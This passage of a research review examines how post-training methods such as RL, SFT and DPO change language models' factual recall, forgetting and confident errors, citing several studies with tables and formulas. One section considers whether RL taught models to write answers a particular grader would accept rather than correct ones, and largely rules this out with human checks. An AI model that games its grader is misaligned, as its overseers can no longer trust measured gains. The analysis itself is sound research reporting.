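None of these tests fully measures recall as WikiProfile defines it. Yang and colleagues asked about each fact in only one wording and one direction. Many of the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found involved facts that a model could produce in one direction but not the other. It is still unknown whether RL would fix those failures.

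### The hardest training questions taught the most

It would be natural to expect RL to learn most from questions of medium difficulty, where nearly every group contains both right and wrong answers. Yang and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They sorted the training questions by the number of right answers among 128 samples, trained separate models on equally large subsets, and calculated

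share of gain recovered = (accuracy with subset − accuracy before RL) / (accuracy with all data − accuracy before RL).

| Right answers among 128 samples | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|
| 65 or more | 31% |
| 3–64 | 70% |
| 0 | 83% |
| Mixture of 0 and 3–64 | 100% |

Questions the model never answered correctly in 128 samples made up only about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone recovered 83% of the gain from training on all the data. Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that these questions "drive" 83% of the gain, which is easy to misread as a share of the total. Training on other subsets can recover much of the same gain, so the percentages add up to far more than 100.

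Easy questions teach little because the answers in a group are usually all correct. It is less obvious why the hardest questions should be better for training than the medium ones. If the correct answer to a question has a probability of 0.5%, it would be missing from 128 samples about half the time. Training samples five answers in each of eight passes, or 40 in all, so the chance of getting at least one correct answer is only about 18%. Most such questions would never produce a reward if that probability stayed the same.

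The average reward on these questions started close to zero and rose steadily. Some of the rise must come from models learning the answers they had been rewarded for. But if rewards on a few questions also made other answers easier to produce, models would start earning rewards on more of the hard questions in later passes. The improvement on test facts suggests that this happened, although the experiment does not show what the models learned from one fact that helped them with another.

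### Training on rare facts, testing on common ones

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) separated the training and test facts still further in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-8B on facts it had probably never seen and tested it on facts it had probably seen often but could not produce.

The researchers estimated what the model had seen by counting how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question appeared close together in Dolma, a large open collection of training text. The training set had 731 questions whose subject and answer never appeared together, and the test set had 208 whose subject and answer did so more than 100 times. The model had failed every question in both sets three times. The sets also covered different relations, with training questions about directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors,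 and test questions about composers, parents, capitals, birthplaces and a few others.

RL raised accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 10.1%, and SFT on the same training questions raised it to 0.96%. For a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, RL reached 7.05% and SFT reached 0.64%. Accuracy started at 0% because the researchers kept only questions that the model had failed. A model will get a few such questions right if it tries again, so some of the gain could have appeared without training, but the SFT result suggests that this effect was small.

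Since the model had trained on no composers, it can't have learned their names from RL. This is good evidence that RL can bring out stored facts, but 10.1% of 208 questions is only 21 right answers. About 60 of the test questions asked for things like a capital, a religion, a sport or an occupation, which a model can sometimes guess from a name. The reward also required only that an accepted answer appear somewhere in the response, so the model could have earned it by mentioning several candidates. Dolma is also only a stand-in for Qwen3's training text, which is not public.

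Even if all 21 answers came from memory, RL did not recover 90% of the facts. These facts had probably appeared more than 100 times in the model's training data. Either the model never stored many of them, or RL with a few hundred questions recovers only a small part of what a model stores but cannot produce.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version on 100 questions about medical codes and on statements of the answers. The average similarity was 0.976 for the statements and 0.966 for the questions. They conclude that post-training mainly changes how a model processes questions and leaves its stored facts intact. The lower similarity for questions fits this conclusion, but the difference is very small, and the instruction-tuned version had gone through several kinds of post-training.

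### Why do SFT and DPO help less?

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, SFT quickly raised accuracy on the training questions but did little for the test questions. SFT trains a model to give the reference answer to a particular question, which the model can do by memorising the answer, without necessarily getting better at recalling other facts. In the experiment with fixed biographies, learning to answer one set of questions also did not carry over to the rest.

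DPO barely changed accuracy on either set. Its answer pairs stayed fixed as the model changed during training. It may also have lowered the probability of wrong answers without raising that of right ones, the weakness PretrainRL was designed to correct. Other ways of choosing the pairs might work better, so this result doesn't show that DPO is ineffective in general.

RL differs from both methods because it keeps sampling new answers from the model as it changes, and because it trains on wrong answers as well as right ones. Yang and colleagues attribute its success to the combination. Zhang and colleagues varied the two features separately and found that only the first made much difference:

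| Method | When the model samples new answers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference answers | never | 0.96% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | once, before training | 2.40% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | for every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO | once, before training | 3.37% |
| GRPO | once per pass through the data | 7.69% |
| GRPO | before every update | 10.1% |

When the model generated new answers for every batch, rejection fine-tuning scored only one test question below GRPO, even though it discards wrong answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points in favour of rejection fine-tuning to about 5 points in favour of GRPO, so using wrong answers could still make some difference.

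The two studies' results may conflict because of how often the models sampled new answers. In Yang and colleagues' version of rejection fine-tuning, the model sampled new answers only after each full pass through the questions. This version was also unstable, and on Llama its accuracy collapsed after an early peak.

### Better recall or better wording?

If the correct answer is "Oasis", a model that replies "probably Oasis, although several Manchester bands played there around that time" has recalled the right band. If a strict grader rejects that reply, training the model to answer only "Oasis" will raise its score without improving its recall.

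SFT can make a model appear to lose knowledge by changing how it answers, and the effect can be large. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical multiple-choice questions and found that its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%. They scored answers by exact match, which requires the model's answer to be the same as a reference answer, apart from details such as capital letters. They then examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning but not after. In 77.3% of them, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format. Adding four examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300. RL can therefore appear to restore knowledge by changing the length or format of answers.

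*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) lets us estimate the size of this effect in RL. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that thinks before answering, on TriviaQA. An exact match earned a reward of 1, a longer answer containing the reference answer earned 0.5, and missing answer tags incurred a small penalty. They then scored the model by exact match and by a more tolerant measure, in which another model picks out the main answer and software checks whether it contains the reference answer.

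| Test | Exact match before RL | Exact match after RL | Tolerant score before RL | Tolerant score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% | 63.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.1% |

On TriviaQA, the exact-match score rose by 27.1 points but the tolerant score rose by only 9.9, so nearly two thirds of the apparent gain came from the form of the answers. The proportion was similar on Natural Questions and higher on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. Recall can improve even when answers match the expected form less often. When Ma and Hewitt told the trained model to think step by step, its exact-match score on Natural Questions fell by 3.1 points and its tolerant score rose by 1.6.

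The remaining 9.9 points on TriviaQA are harder to explain by a change of format. For example, the original model attributed *Plain Tales from the Hills* to "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model immediately answered Rudyard Kipling. Ma and Hewitt do not report removing test questions that shared a fact with the training questions, but the model also improved, by a smaller amount, on Natural Questions, which is a different set of questions.

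The model did not appear to reason better after training. Its thinking on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and it often reached the right answer sooner. On one question about a Mexican dam, its thinking named Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before reaching Mexico. RL rewards the whole text that led to a right answer, including any false claims in it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that models memorise these claims, which is one way post-training can add errors.

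As in Yang and colleagues' experiments, SFT was less effective. Ma and Hewitt fine-tuned the model once on its own correct answers and the thinking that led to them, which raised its tolerant score on TriviaQA by 3.7 points. When they fine-tuned it on the reference answers without any real thinking, at most 26% of its answers contained the reference answer. The original model scored 45% when it had to answer without thinking, so the loss of thinking can explain only part of the drop.

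### Did the grader inflate the results?

Yang and colleagues used a grader that accepts different wordings, so the problem with exact match affects their results less. But Qwen2.5-72B both assigned the rewards in training and graded the test, so RL could have trained the models to write answers that this particular grader is more likely to accept.

One of their own results seems to support this suspicion. When they gave rewards by exact match instead, the gains on Natural Questions almost disappeared:

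| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| Exact match | 32.1% | 24.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% |

The researchers attribute the worse result with exact match to a shortage of rewards. Exact match rejects many right answers, so more groups contain no reward and the model learns nothing from them. This explanation is plausible. The result also counts against the idea that RL teaches only format, because exact match requires the reference format more strictly than the Qwen2.5-72B grader does and should then have worked at least as well. The result does not settle whether the models had learned to give answers the grader would accept regardless of whether they were right.

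For that, Yang and colleagues had people check 200 answers, half from before RL and half from after.

| Answers judged right, out of 100 | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| By people | 56 | 64 |
| By Qwen2.5-72B | 45 | 59 |

The grader accepted 80 answers, and people considered none of them wrong. That is enough to rule out frequent cheating, but not a few per cent of wrong answers being accepted. The grader's only mistakes were rejecting right answers, 11 before RL and 5 afterwards, so part of the measured improvement came from fewer of these rejections. The grader recorded a gain of 14 right answers, and people recorded a gain of 8. With only 100 answers from each stage, the human figure is too uncertain to show an improvement by itself, but it suggests that the true gain in recall was smaller than the headline figures.

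The SFT results also make it unlikely that RL's gains came only from better formatting. Training on thousands of short reference answers should teach a model to answer briefly, yet SFT added only 1.4 points on Natural Questions, compared with 14.4 from RL. SFT may have improved formatting while damaging recall, which would hide some of the benefit of better formatting. Even so, RL probably improved recall by several points in these models and in Ma and Hewitt's.

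The amount of training may matter too. Atmakuru and Goyal trained six finished open models on TriviaQA, and test accuracy rose by an average of only 3.22%. They made two passes through 3,609 questions, whereas Yang and colleagues made eight passes through 10,000, about eleven times as much training. The models and methods also differed, so the comparison only suggests that short runs miss some of the benefit.

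### Facts that RL does not reach

The failure on SimpleQA has two possible explanations. One is that RL had little to learn from, because the models got only about 4% of the questions right before training and few groups of answers contained a reward. The other is that the weights don't contain most of the facts.

The first explanation is incomplete. Models that trained on the other question sets received plenty of rewards and improved on each other's tests, but they still made little progress on SimpleQA. GPT-OSS-20B, which also trained on TriviaQA, learned to phrase its few right answers on SimpleQA better. Its exact-match score rose significantly, from 1.8% to 3.3%, but the change in its tolerant score, from 3.5% to 4.1%, was not statistically significant.

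By contrast, WikiExpert, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on rewritten Wikipedia text, scored more than three times as high as its base model on the same test. The experiments so far suggest that models have to learn the missing SimpleQA facts from text. Some of these facts may be stored too weakly for any of these RL runs to recover them, but a developer would fix that in much the same way, by training the model on text that contains them.

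Atmakuru and Goyal also applied the two kinds of training in sequence. They continued pre-training models on unfamiliar articles and short books, then used SFT and finally RL on questions about those texts. The RL stage raised accuracy on held-out questions by 8.93% on average, almost three times the gain on TriviaQA. They suggest that the finished models may already have had much of the knowledge that TriviaQA requires. RL may help more with newly added facts because the model has had less training in answering questions about them.

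## When does post-training make factual errors worse?

The simplest way to add a fact missing from a model's weights would be to include it in the fine-tuning data as a question and answer. SFT can store facts this way, but the model may lose other facts it could already produce. RL and DPO also have drawbacks, which can arise even when a developer only wants the model to make better use of the facts it already stores.

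### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

The 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and others, which Calderon and colleagues cite in favour of post-training, also found that it can make factual errors worse. Before fine-tuning, the researchers asked the model each question repeatedly, with different examples in the prompt. They called a fact "highly known" if the model always answered correctly and "unknown" if it never did, with two levels in between. During fine-tuning, the model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones. The more unknown facts the training data contained, the more often the model later failed on facts it had known.

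The researchers didn't test whether the model could complete a source passage, so some of the facts they classed as "unknown" may have been encoded but hard to recall.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They sorted facts by asking each question 20 times, then fine-tuned the models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. To measure forgetting, they tested the models on other highly known facts left out of the fine-tuning data. The figures below are for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the other two showed the same trends.

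In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format and answered 93% of the held-out questions correctly. Its accuracy on these questions then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall, so the damage came from the unknown facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

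They also trained only some of the weights. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which lets a token use information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Earlier research links the feed-forward part to the storage of facts.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Held-out facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
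| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, without unknown facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

The first row shows that SFT can add facts, contrary to the strict form of the hypothesis. The model learned nearly 7,600 new answers, but the researchers tested it on questions it had trained on, which is weak evidence of recall in new contexts. It also lost about 15 of every 100 facts it had known. If the held-out facts are representative, a model that knew more than about 50,000 facts of these kinds would lose more than it gained.

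It is hard to be sure which real facts are new to a model trained on much of the web. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, avoided this problem by inventing people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They continued pre-training Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts about some of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about them. In other versions, they replaced all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as the university, with questions about people who were not in the pre-training data.

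This cut accuracy on that attribute by more than half, even though the model had learned the tested facts in continued pre-training. Accuracy fell less on the other three attributes, probably because the fine-tuning data still included known facts about them. It also fell on real-world questions.

Dang and colleagues then varied the share of unknown facts from 5% to 100%. When they kept the remaining known facts about the attribute in the training data, accuracy declined slowly until unknown facts dominated, but when they removed those known facts, accuracy fell steeply even with few unknown facts. So a small set of new facts can greatly reduce accuracy if it is the model's only training on that kind of question. They also report that adding a few known facts near the end of training substantially reduces the harm.

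### Why do similar names interfere?

Teaching a model new facts could damage its knowledge of old ones for several reasons. The weights might have no room left. SFT might teach the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. Or the weight changes that store a new fact might also alter the model's answers to similar questions.

To compare these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which country each of many invented places was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points. With codes, it never fell by more than 4 points, however many facts they added.

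A shortage of storage space would not explain this difference, and the model should have had plenty. Recording one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so recording a million of them takes about 8 million bits, plus the bits needed for the names. A model with 1.5 billion parameters could store 3 billion bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's best rate of 2 bits per parameter.

The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens of a name-like place with pieces of code. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the invented places were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

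| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is good evidence that similarity matters. It is also evidence against the model having learned a general habit of answering, since every version of the data rewarded answers equally. The model might still have learned to answer too readily only when a question contained something that looked like a town, which is harder to rule out.

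Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified mathematical model of memory. In this model, every subject x has a vector kₓ and every possible answer y has a vector u_y. Storing a fact links the two vectors, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. When training teaches the model that subject j has answer a, the score of answer y for another subject h changes by

η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩.

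Here η is the size of the training step, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how much two vectors overlap. Suppose the new fact is that Bergadena is in Greece. The first factor shifts scores towards Greece. The second determines how much of this shift also applies to Milan, depending on how similar the model's representations of Milan and Bergadena are. If enough of these shifts accumulate, Greece replaces Italy as the model's answer for Milan.

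With many new facts, the researchers estimate the chance of forgetting the fact about h as

g(m / (η √(S / d))), where S = Σⱼ ⟨k_j, k_h⟩².

The function g decreases as its input grows, m is the lead of the correct answer over its nearest rival, and d is the number of dimensions of the vectors. A fact with a small lead is therefore easier to lose. Long-tail facts would be at particular risk if models store them more weakly. The main experiment could not show this because it tested only facts the model had known very well.

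The formula predicts the right order in the table above, but not the amounts of forgetting. Based on the measured similarities, a million random codes would accumulate about 40 times as much squared overlap as 10,000 name-like places, yet the codes caused less forgetting. The similarities in the table therefore can't simply be used as the overlap in the formula. Kaplan and colleagues say their account is qualitative and predicts only the order.

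Dang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention. After the model learned unknown facts, its attention to the person's name at the start of its answer was weaker, and the more this attention fell, the more errors the model made. With less attention to the name, the answer depends more on the rest of the question, which is the same for everyone. But changes to the attention weights can't be the whole cause, because training only the feed-forward weights did just as much damage in the other experiment. Attention can still shift in that case, since it depends on what the feed-forward parts compute, so weaker attention to names may be a result of the interference.

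### Keeping the old facts

Leaving unknown facts out of the fine-tuning data prevents most of the increase in factual errors, but the developer must first test what the model knows. Training only the attention weights has a similar effect without this test, because the model learns the format and hardly any new facts. Neither method repairs encoding failures.

For that purpose, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy, the "teacher". They then trained on all the facts with the loss

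L = L_task + λ × KL(teacher ‖ model).

L_task is the usual next-token loss. The KL term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, is the weight on that term. They computed both terms on the same training questions, so they did not need a collection of old facts to protect.

With the self-distillation loss, accuracy on held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before, with a difference of less than 1.5 points. Methods that instead limit changes to the weights left held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

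Half of the facts in this experiment were unknown to the model, a proportion that is unlikely in ordinary post-training. So the researchers also fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally.

| Training on Alpaca | Preferred responses | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
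| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Kaplan and colleagues emphasise that standard SFT finished 7.4 points below the best accuracy any run reached, but it lost only 2.6 points compared with the model before fine-tuning. On ordinary instruction data, SFT reduced accuracy much less than in the main experiment, and self-distillation raised it slightly without making the responses worse.

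It is unclear whether the model still stores the facts it can no longer produce. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some may remain in the weights. In the study of medical fine-tuning, putting four examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the answers that seemed lost, though most of those failures were due to the form of the answer. If the facts lost after SFT on new facts are also still stored, then SFT fixes encoding failures for the new facts but causes recall failures for others. Running WikiProfile's completion tasks on the lost facts would show how often this happens.

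Adding facts during pre-training may not avoid the problem. The memory formula doesn't depend on the stage of training, and Lin and colleagues saw what looks like a similar decline as they added rewritten Wikipedia pages. Ordinary text helped reverse that decline, but a typical SFT dataset is far smaller and narrower than pre-training data, so it offers less of this protection unless the developer deliberately adds ordinary text.

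### Rewarding false claims in a model's thinking

RL can add factual errors even when the developer isn't trying to teach new facts, because rewarding a right answer also rewards any false claims in the reasoning before it. Atmakuru and Goyal give the example of a model that correctly answers "Mount Everest" after placing the mountain in Arizona in its reasoning. The update makes both the right answer and the claim about Arizona more likely.

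They measured this effect in six models, using the same RL runs that raised accuracy on TriviaQA and on unfamiliar articles and short books. For each training question that the model had answered correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others, they picked a correct sample at random. GPT-4.1-mini then found a false claim in the thinking, checked it against the source text or the web, and wrote a multiple-choice question in which the false claim counted as the right option. The other three options were plausible alternatives. The memorisation score for a claim is

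m = average recognition after the model made the claim − recognition just before,

where recognition is how often the model picks its own false claim. The researchers estimated both terms from eight copies of the model saved during the first pass through the training questions.

Recognition rose by 4.83 points on average for claims from rewarded samples, and by 0.17 points for false claims that the models made on questions they never trained on. A further comparison, averaged here over the six models, used false claims from thinking that led to a wrong answer.

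| Source of the false claims | Articles and books | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded answers to training questions | +5.66 | +4.01 |
| Answers to held-out questions | +0.47 | −0.13 |
| Wrong answers to training questions | −0.17 | −1.98 |

The claims in the last row also came from training questions. But the models recognised false claims more often only if the claims had led to a reward, so the reward must be the main cause.

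The models memorised claims they had taken back just as strongly as claims they had let stand. The average difference was less than 0.1 points. This makes sense if one considers what RL does to the text. It makes the false claim more probable at the point where it occurs, and it makes the later correction more probable after such a claim. It doesn't make the claim itself less likely. (The labels for retracted and unretracted claims were right about 90% of the time when one of the researchers checked them, so they could have blurred a small difference.)

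Harder questions led to more memorisation, probably because GRPO gives rare correct answers a larger advantage. If one of eight sampled answers is correct, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven are correct, each has an advantage of +0.38. A false claim in the single correct answer is reinforced seven times as strongly as one in any of the seven. Yang and colleagues found that training on these hard questions improved models' recall of other facts the most, so dropping them would lose some of the benefit.

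False claims were also common in a sample of rewarded thinking, appearing in 27–55% of sentences, depending on the model and the question set.

### What the multiple-choice test can show

Recognising a false claim among four options is much easier than producing it in reply to an open question. Before training with the reward, the models already picked their own false claims 40% of the time on TriviaQA and 74% on the articles and books, when random guessing would give 25%. On many questions, the false claim may have been the most plausible option.

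When Atmakuru and Goyal checked 200 of the TriviaQA questions, only 39 included the true answer. On these 39, the model picked the true answer 27 times at the start of RL and 15 times after one pass through the data. The number of times it picked the false claim rose from 8 to 14. These numbers are small, but they suggest that rewarding false claims can lead a model to choose them over facts it was able to recognise.

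Two other results make it unlikely that the test created the effect. When "None of the above" replaced one of the wrong alternatives, the models chose that option 7.23 points less often after the reward than before. The probability of generating the false claim from the original question also rose sharply, but not for claims from held-out questions. Still, none of these tests measures how many more false statements a user would see.

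The final answers improved in the same runs. During the pass in which the researchers scored memorisation, accuracy on held-out questions rose by an average of about 7 points for the articles and books and just under 2 points for TriviaQA. Both can happen because the false claims usually concern details mentioned along the way. A test of similar questions that scored only a mountain's name would miss an error about where the mountain is.

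Atmakuru and Goyal did not find a good remedy. Continued training did not remove the memorised claims, and PPO produced about as much memorisation as GRPO. Adding a KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, lowered the score by only 0.52 points, but they used a small weight of 0.001, so a stronger penalty might do more. Checking every claim in the model's thinking would take a lot of work, and it's not obvious how a grader should treat claims that the model later corrects. Penalising them could discourage the self-correction that helps with mathematics.

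Leaving out the thinking might be better when RL is meant to improve recall. Yang and colleagues trained their models to give a short answer straight away, which leaves no intermediate claims to reward, and still saw large gains. Ma and Hewitt rewarded answers that followed about 100 tokens of thinking, so their model could have memorised false claims from its thinking. The effect on TriviaQA shows that this problem can arise even when RL targets recall, since the models probably stored many of the relevant facts already.

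### More confident errors

Post-training can also make a model's errors harder to notice. If a model gives low probability to its wrong answers, software can flag or withhold them. This stops working when the model gives wrong answers nearly as much probability as correct ones.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five pre-trained models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁, …, p_T, they defined confidence as

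(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T),

the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if this value was at least 0.95. This is a measure of confidence per token. If each token of a four-token name has a probability of 0.95, the whole name has a probability of only 0.81.

The table also shows what share of each model's confident answers were wrong, calculated from the published counts.

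| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Wrong among confident answers, base | Wrong among confident answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times more common after post-training. Part of the increase comes from post-trained models giving more confident answers overall, including correct ones. But the last two columns show that confident answers also became less reliable. About one in thirty of the base models' confident answers were wrong, compared with between one in ten and one in four for the post-trained models.

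Raising the confidence threshold helps only a little. Discarding the least confident fifth of the models' confident answers raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for the post-trained Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B.

The Allen Institute trained the Tülu 3 models from Llama 3.1 8B and released one after each stage of post-training. Comparing them shows where in post-training factual errors increase.

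| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After RL | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Each stage added both right and wrong confident answers, and confident errors increased most after DPO. The answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length can't explain much of the change. Length mattered a great deal in another series, based on Mistral-7B. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT because the model had started to answer in longer sentences whose ordinary words lowered its average confidence.

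This side effect is hard to avoid when a developer uses post-training to improve recall, because the training works by making a stored answer more probable than its rivals. In the Boardwalk example, the model should become more confident about Oasis, but it is a problem if the model also becomes more confident in its guesses about bands whose history it doesn't store. A developer who trains only on recall failures therefore still needs to check calibration on facts the model lacks.

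### How much of the increase comes from the prompt?

The base and post-trained models in the main comparison received different prompts. To find out how much this mattered, Huang and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3-8B with and without the special formatting that marks a chat message. Of these models, only LLaMA-3-8B was not in the main comparison.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, plain prompt |
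|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

With the plain prompt, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that weight changes account for most of the increase. Their counts of added errors don't support this, because removing the chat format eliminated about half of the added confident errors in Mistral-7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B.

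Part of the remaining difference may come from the prompts rather than the weights. The researchers describe the plain prompt as identical to the one for the base models, but the base models also received two example questions with short answers and an instruction to give only the name. The post-trained models received only the question. This could have changed the length of the post-trained models' answers, and so raised or lowered their measured confidence.

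Other figures are also inconsistent. Confident errors in Qwen3-8B rise 35-fold in the main comparison but 10-fold in the prompt test. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% after post-training in the main comparison, but a separate breakdown by question set implies a rise from about 36% to 48%. All of these results show an increase in confident errors, but its size is uncertain. It is also unclear whether post-training made the models less accurate as well as less well calibrated.

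Grading is a smaller concern. The researchers marked an answer correct only if it contained an accepted name, which could reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Two annotators checked 500 answers marked as confident errors and confirmed that 493 were wrong, so grading mistakes are far too rare to produce a tenfold increase.

### Limiting how far DPO pushes

DPO trains a model to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of a preferred answer and a rejected one. Its loss is −log σ(z), where z measures how far training has widened this gap. The slope of the loss, −σ(−z), approaches zero as z grows but never reaches it, so widening the gap further always lowers the loss. Huang and colleagues argue that when a model lacks the relevant fact, it can widen the gap only by becoming more certain without good reason.

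They put a limit on z:

L = −log σ(min(z, M)), with M = 3.8 × exp(−H / ln V).

H is the entropy of the original model's first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The limit is 3.8 when the original model is certain (H is zero) and falls to about 2.3 when H is half its maximum. Once a pair of answers reaches its limit, it no longer affects the weights.

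The researchers further trained a post-trained version of Mistral-7B on 3,000 pairs of answers, with and without this limit. Before this training, the model made 1,615 confident errors.

| Passes through the data | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, limited DPO | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, limited DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
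| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The limit reduced confident errors by 35.3% after eight passes, but by only 2.4% after one. This is expected from the formula, because at z = 3.8 the slope of the ordinary loss has already fallen to about 4% of its value at the start of training. Removing what remains therefore matters only if training continues for a long time. Huang and colleagues call the ten-pass experiment a stress test.

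The limit prevents a lot of the damage from training too long, including a loss of accuracy. It does little about the confident errors the model made before this extra training, since even the best result in the table is only 8% below the starting point. Calibration across all levels of confidence also still worsened with the limit. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 28 points after one pass to 36 after ten, compared with 41 for ordinary DPO.

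## What can thinking or search at answer time do without retraining?

Every fix described so far changes a model's weights, and several of them damaged other facts or made the model more confident in its errors. A developer can instead leave the weights alone and let the model think or use a search engine before it answers. Thinking can draw only on what the weights already contain, so it should help mainly when the model has stored a fact but fails to recall it. Search brings in outside text, so it can also supply facts the model never stored.

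### Why would thinking help with a one-step question?

Thinking is useful for working out which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died, because the model must find the year before the album. The Boardwalk question has no such step, but Calderon and colleagues consider three ways thinking could still help. It might make the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. It might let the model work out the answer from other facts, or it might help the model find the stored fact itself.

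They reject variety as the main cause in models trained to think, because those models answered the same question more consistently with thinking than without it. They favour the last explanation over the second because their questions need no deduction and because thinking helped far more with encoded facts. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that these models could not recall directly. For unencoded facts, the paper gives 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. Gemma 3 models, which were only told to reason step by step, gained much less. Their recall failures peaked at 40% of all facts without thinking and 33% with it.

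Thinking reduced the share of all facts that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall from 34% and 26%, respectively, to 11–12%. The gains were largest where recall without thinking was weakest. In Gemini-3-Pro, thinking raised recall of encoded facts by 20 percentage points for the least-viewed pages and 11 for the most-viewed. In GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, leaving a gap of 2 points between them.

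Both patterns may arise because a model that thinks can write part of the context it needs to recall a fact. In WikiProfile's encoding tasks, models recall a fact when given a passage but not when given only a question. Asked which band Bobby Paterson formed, a model that thinks can name several Scottish bands and check who founded each one. This requires only the link from the band to Paterson, so thinking could answer the question even if the weights lack the link from Paterson to the band.

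The recovery is less dramatic than it looks, because WikiProfile requires a model to pass all four questions about a fact. With thinking, the model often had to correct its answer to only one question, rather than recall a fact it could never produce before.

### Extra computation or useful facts?

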